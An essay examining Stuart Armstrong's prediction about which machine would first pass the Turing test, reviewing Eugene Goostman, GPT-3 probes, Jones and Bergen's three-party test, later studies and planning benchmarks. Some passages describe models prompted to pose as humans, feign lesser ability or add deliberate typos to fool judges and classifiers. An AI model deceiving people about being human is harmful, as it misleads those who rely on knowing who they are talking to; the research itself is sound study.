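A machine's makers could also prepare it for the new tests. In the discussion of the follow-up post, Armstrong said it would be huge evidence of general intelligence if a program optimised for language could control a mechanical arm well enough to catch balls. A commenter replied that computers can easily predict a ball's path from a model of the scene, and that engineers could add a module for this to any conversational program. Armstrong answered that this is why a machine's origin matters. Catching the ball is good evidence only if the machine developed the skill without such a module. A judge using his out-of-domain tests therefore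 still needs to know what the machine was built to do, because otherwise the judge can't tell which tests are outside its domain.

Bugmaster complained that this was starting to sound like a "Turing Test of the gaps". The phrase plays on "god of the gaps", which means crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained. Testers would start with chatting because it was hard to automate, move on to composing music once machines could chat, and then to calculus once machines could compose. Bugmaster saw no reason to hold computers to a higher standard than people, most of whom can't compose music either.

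Jiro replied that a machine would fail only if its pattern of inability differed from a human's, not because of any single failure. If it said it had no ear for music, the questioner would try something else. Suppose each of ten tasks is too hard for half of all people. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would fail all ten, so a contestant who did would probably be a machine. Said Achmiz objected that the abilities are correlated, and that plenty of people can't compose, paint, write poems or make videos. Jiro agreed that a list of purely creative tasks would be a poor test, and said a competent questioner would include other kinds.

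This makes the test fairer to machines, but it doesn't stop sceptics from inventing a harder test after every success. To prevent that, the testers would have to commit beforehand to what counts as success outside the machine's training.

In June 2014 Armstrong asked LessWrong's readers to come up with better Turing tests, partly to give AI designers something to aim at. This is in tension with his earlier advice to keep the tests secret, since publishing a target encourages the same kind of optimisation. One commenter feared that a new test would inspire more programs that were useful only for passing it, and thought designers should aim at real problems instead. Another thought the old test was still a good sign of generality in systems built for other purposes, since a share-trading program that started asking good questions about business ethics would no longer be a narrow system.

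### No domains of stupidity

Armstrong's follow-up post, subtitled "no domains of stupidity", started from the "no free lunch" theorems in mathematics. He took them to show that no algorithm can do well in every environment, since a cleverer being could always design an environment that penalised that particular algorithm. He therefore asked only that a machine not perform stupidly in a new environment.

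A commenter objected that humans would also fail in a world where whatever has happened before becomes less likely to happen again, because people who learned from experience in the usual way would keep making mistakes. The commenter asked what the point was of a definition that nothing satisfies. Another noted that people fail at much more ordinary tasks, such as finding a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong replied that general intelligence is a matter of degree and that his criterion was not yet well defined. He also admitted that his tests were unfair to machines and that he couldn't think of any that would reliably catch narrow machines without also failing some general ones.

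In the comments on the original post, he gave a version that avoids the strange world. It requires that a machine not be "extremely stupid in any area that humans possess minimal competence at". Most humans would meet this requirement, but only because it is based on human abilities.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject that standard. They argue that any way of combining abilities at different tasks into a single score is arbitrary, and that AI systems will probably have very different strengths and weaknesses from ours. An image classifier may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that humans fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to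 a being immune to them, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre failure on one task, or on a small range of tasks, does not disprove even outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent performance on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, does not prove a broad range of abilities. The second point supports Armstrong's doubts about a machine that passes a test of conversation, but the first counts against his revised criterion. For example, a machine might talk, plan and do calculus well but be hopeless at counting. Armstrong's criterion would disqualify it because most people can count, whereas Chilson and Schwitzgebel would ask how many other goals it could reach, and in how many settings. A super-chatterbot would not count as generally intelligent under either approach, because it fails at almost everything except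 conversation.

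## How the prediction fares against chatbots and language models

Thirteen months after Armstrong's post, a candidate appeared for the kind of program he had predicted. In June 2014, the organisers of a chatbot competition announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. The program posed as a child who wasn't fluent in English, which excused its mistakes. Each judge had five minutes for two simultaneous conversations, and one judge estimated that this left room for only four or five exchanges in each. The result beat the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, which was never a pass mark, but two judges in three had still spotted the program.

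The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Goostman whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger. Goostman said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. The LessWrong commenter's question about a big toe and a 747 would probably have exposed it too. Goostman was a dedicated system with no other talents, as Armstrong had expected, but it was bad at conversation, while his super-chatterbots were supposed to be nearly perfect at it. If the announcement counts as a pass, Armstrong won his bet, but the test was very weak.

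After the publicity, Armstrong correctly predicted in *The future of the Turing test and intelligence measures* that announcements of a pass would become more common, and that long arguments would follow about whether each was a true pass.

### GPT-3 and the missing diary entry

Large language models eventually did much better, though they were not built for the test. A model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast collection of human writing. Training compares each prediction with what the writer wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely. Developers then usually train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. More recently, they have also rewarded models for solving problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

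In 2021 Armstrong tried to trick GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He gave it a list of instructions for continuing a text, including to identify itself, avoid lists, spell out numbers and write every third sentence in another language. The list broke several of its own rules and ended mid-sentence with the words "The problems began when I started to". GPT-3 continued with facts about a children's novel, *Island of the Blue Dolphins*, and ignored nearly all the instructions. Armstrong concluded that its behaviour gave no sign that it had understood them.

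Armstrong used a diary that records the weather to explain the difference between predicting text and modelling the world. GPT-3 could write a plausible next entry by continuing the pattern of earlier ones. It could also, in principle, predict tomorrow's weather and then what the diarist would write about it. Telling which method it used requires a case where the two give different results. Suppose the last entry says that if tomorrow is sunny, the diarist will go away for two days and leave the diary at home. A model of the world that predicts sunshine would also predict a blank page, while continuing the pattern would produce another entry.

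Armstrong thought a model would use textual patterns wherever they worked, because they are easier to learn. The model might then outperform humans in most situations but still fail at some things humans find easy, and its successes would not fix those failures. For reasons like this, he suspected that GPT-3's successors might never become generally intelligent.

One commenter objected that Armstrong's prompt had no right answer. The commenter said that the instructions contradicted one another, and that the text broke off partway through them, with nothing to indicate that they had ended and the task had begun. People also do badly on such tasks, the commenter added, giving the example of a classroom game that most people fail, in which pupils are told to read all the instructions before starting and the last one is to write only their name. Armstrong replied that he had only limited access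 to GPT-3 and would like to see others try versions that were easier for humans.

Next, in a simpler experiment, he gave GPT-3 a repetitive text about a woman going to work each day, with "She died on Friday the 5th" in front of every line. GPT-3 gave a probability of more than 99.7 per cent to her going to work on the Saturday. When he mentioned the death only once, that fell to about 43 per cent, and "she was found dead" rose to about 34 per cent. Repeating the fact had strengthened the pattern so much that GPT-3 continued it despite what the fact meant. Armstrong now credited GPT-3 with some understanding of words, but not a lot. This is better evidence than the trick instructions, because nearly any adult would pass this test, but it comes from an early model.

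### The three-party test

The best-known claim that a machine has passed the Turing test comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), first released in 2025. Earlier experiments often used a two-party version, in which a judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human. Jones and Bergen followed Turing by having the judge talk to a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for five minutes. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid participants from the research website Prolific. Each person played four rounds as judge and four as the human witness.

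They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A minimal prompt told the model it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave it some background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The figures are the percentage of times judges picked the machine as the human, so guessing would produce 50 per cent.

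| System | Persona prompt | Minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA (uses no prompt) | – | 23% |

When GPT-4.5 was given the persona prompt, judges took it for the human more often than they chose the real person, so the two were not strictly indistinguishable. Reversing every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have given the right answer 73 per cent of the time, which means the conversations contained clues about which witness was the machine, but the judges misread them.

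With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges, even though GPT-4.5 could write working programs and answer difficult questions in many subjects and ELIZA could do neither. A test of general intelligence should separate the two easily. Bergen, of UC San Diego, said in the university's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

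The judges also did not use the free questioning that Armstrong's critics had relied on. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick for getting a model to drop its instructions, but few judges did either. The commenter who proposed linking questions about toes and sonnets was describing a much better interrogator than the average participant.

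### Longer tests and better judges

Armstrong had said that a longer test would make him more confident in a machine that passed. Jones and Bergen ran a further experiment with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute conversations. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The fair comparison for LLaMa is with the Prolific workers in the five-minute test, who had picked it 65 per cent of the time. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little, but they still picked LLaMa as the human more often than not.

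In May 2026 a Finnish experiment removed the time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, since Finnish makes up far less of the training data than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In 36 games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human and three were undecided. The test was less demanding than its length suggests, because the judges were also answering other people's questions and typically asked only five of their own. The researchers also told the model roughly how long each human answer was, which hid differences in length that could have given it away. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

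ChatGPT 5.2 had written its own role prompt for this experiment, after reading the same description of the game as the human players. That counts against Bergen's remark that the models in his study could appear human but perhaps couldn't work out what it would take, since at least one later model could work this out.

Finnish judges who relied on language, especially slang, did worse than chance. Those who probed for the known weaknesses of language models seemed to do better, though the numbers were small. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and the slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges with firsthand experience of a subject may be harder to fool, at least on that subject.

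Software may be even better at telling models from people. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a human and one by a model, to more than 3,800 people. These judges identified GPT-5's answers less often than GPT-4's, but still more often than chance. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, was about 98 per cent accurate with GPT-4's answers and 93 per cent with GPT-5's. The text therefore contained enough information to tell human from model, and most of the judges' errors came from not using it. The study tested single answers, not conversations, so a model that is prompted to adopt a persona and makes deliberate typos might be harder to classify.

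### Whether these results count as passes

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether language models have passed "the" Turing test, because there are only various tests resembling Turing's. He says language models have passed with "credulous" judges, who have an ordinary conversation and take the machine at face value, but not with "incredulous" judges, who are experts probing for the abilities that intelligence requires.

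That is a reasonable description of the evidence, since the published passes mostly involve students and paid volunteers. But Rapaport's incredulous judge would do more than question the machine more sharply. Rapaport's requirements include caring about the truth, having motives of one's own and belonging to a social world, and a machine could lack all of these and still be indistinguishable from a person in a typed conversation. A judge who fails the machine for lacking them is testing for intelligence directly, as Armstrong wanted judges to do, and is no longer running a Turing test.

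Rapaport's list also includes planning, by which he means making plans that the system will carry out itself, not advice for a user. In January 2026 he wrote that there was no evidence language models could make such plans. He added that the models were improving almost daily and might already do some of the things he said they couldn't.

### Plans that sound good but fail

Planning is the one ability that *The flawed Turing test* specifically says a super-chatterbot would lack. Researchers have tested planning with Blocksworld, a traditional puzzle in which a solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A computer can follow the proposed moves and check whether they produce the required arrangement, so a plan that only sounds sensible will fail.

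The internet is full of text about stacking blocks, so a model that solves these puzzles might be reciting it. To test this, researchers give everything in the puzzle an irrelevant name ("pick up" becomes "attack") but keep the rules the same. A conventional planning program does just as well on the renamed puzzles, because it doesn't use the meanings of the words. Valmeekam and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and fewer than one in twenty of the renamed ones. Ten years after Armstrong's post, the best language model available planned much as he had said a super-chatterbot would.

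Newer models soon did better. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that it solved nearly all the ordinary puzzles and about half the renamed ones. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-established planning program. Renaming still lowered the scores of all the models they tested, but by less than it had for earlier models. Familiar words evidently still help, but a model that was only parroting would have failed the renamed problems.

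Puzzles with fixed rules are much easier to plan for than real projects, so these scores don't show how well a model's long-term plans would work. They also don't address Rapaport's question, which was about plans that a model makes for itself and carries out.

A proof can also sound good and be wrong, and models have become much better at proofs too. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that the model solved five of the six problems in that year's contest for secondary-school students. The contest's own graders marked the proofs, so one that only sounded good would have lost points.

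### Was the first model to pass narrow?

If GPT-4.5 was the first machine to pass a serious version of the Turing test, Armstrong was wrong to predict that the first to pass would be good only at chatting. OpenAI built GPT-4.5 as a general assistant, and it could do a good deal of calculus, which Armstrong had suggested as a way to test a chatterbot.

Armstrong had expected convincing conversation to come before the other abilities, but it came after many of them. Models could already answer questions on most subjects when judges could still easily identify them, partly because they knew too much. In Jones and Bergen's study, some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who chose as human the witness that didn't know something. The persona prompt worked partly by making the model seem less capable than it was.

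Armstrong has a partial defence. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt and two main models by testing five prompts and seven models and keeping those that did best. This optimised for the test, though only at the last step, and roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score. Goodhart's law therefore partly explains the performance, but not the underlying intelligence.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 was generally intelligent. Models of its generation still did badly at unfamiliar planning tasks, so it probably wouldn't have met Armstrong's "no domains of stupidity" standard. But it was far broader than Watson or the drilled pupils in his example, so "narrow" is the wrong word for it, and even more so for later models, which can write Olympiad proofs. The later models' abilities were still uneven in 2025, when just renaming the moves in a puzzle lowered their scores. Armstrong suspected in 2021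 that such models might beat humans at most things and fail at some easy ones, which was a better forecast than his bet.

Armstrong asked judges to consider a system's provenance. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human conversation, so talking like a human is weak evidence of a human-like mind, for the reasons given in the likelihood calculation and the mimicry argument. Developers also train them on mathematics and code, so calculus is no longer an out-of-domain test for a chatbot.

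But training explains away a success only if it provides some other way to get the result. A model can learn small talk from examples, but it could not have learned the Olympiad proofs that way, because the contest sets new problems every year. Its training in mathematics is a reason not to assume it would be equally good at, say, running a school, but it is no reason to doubt that it can do mathematics.
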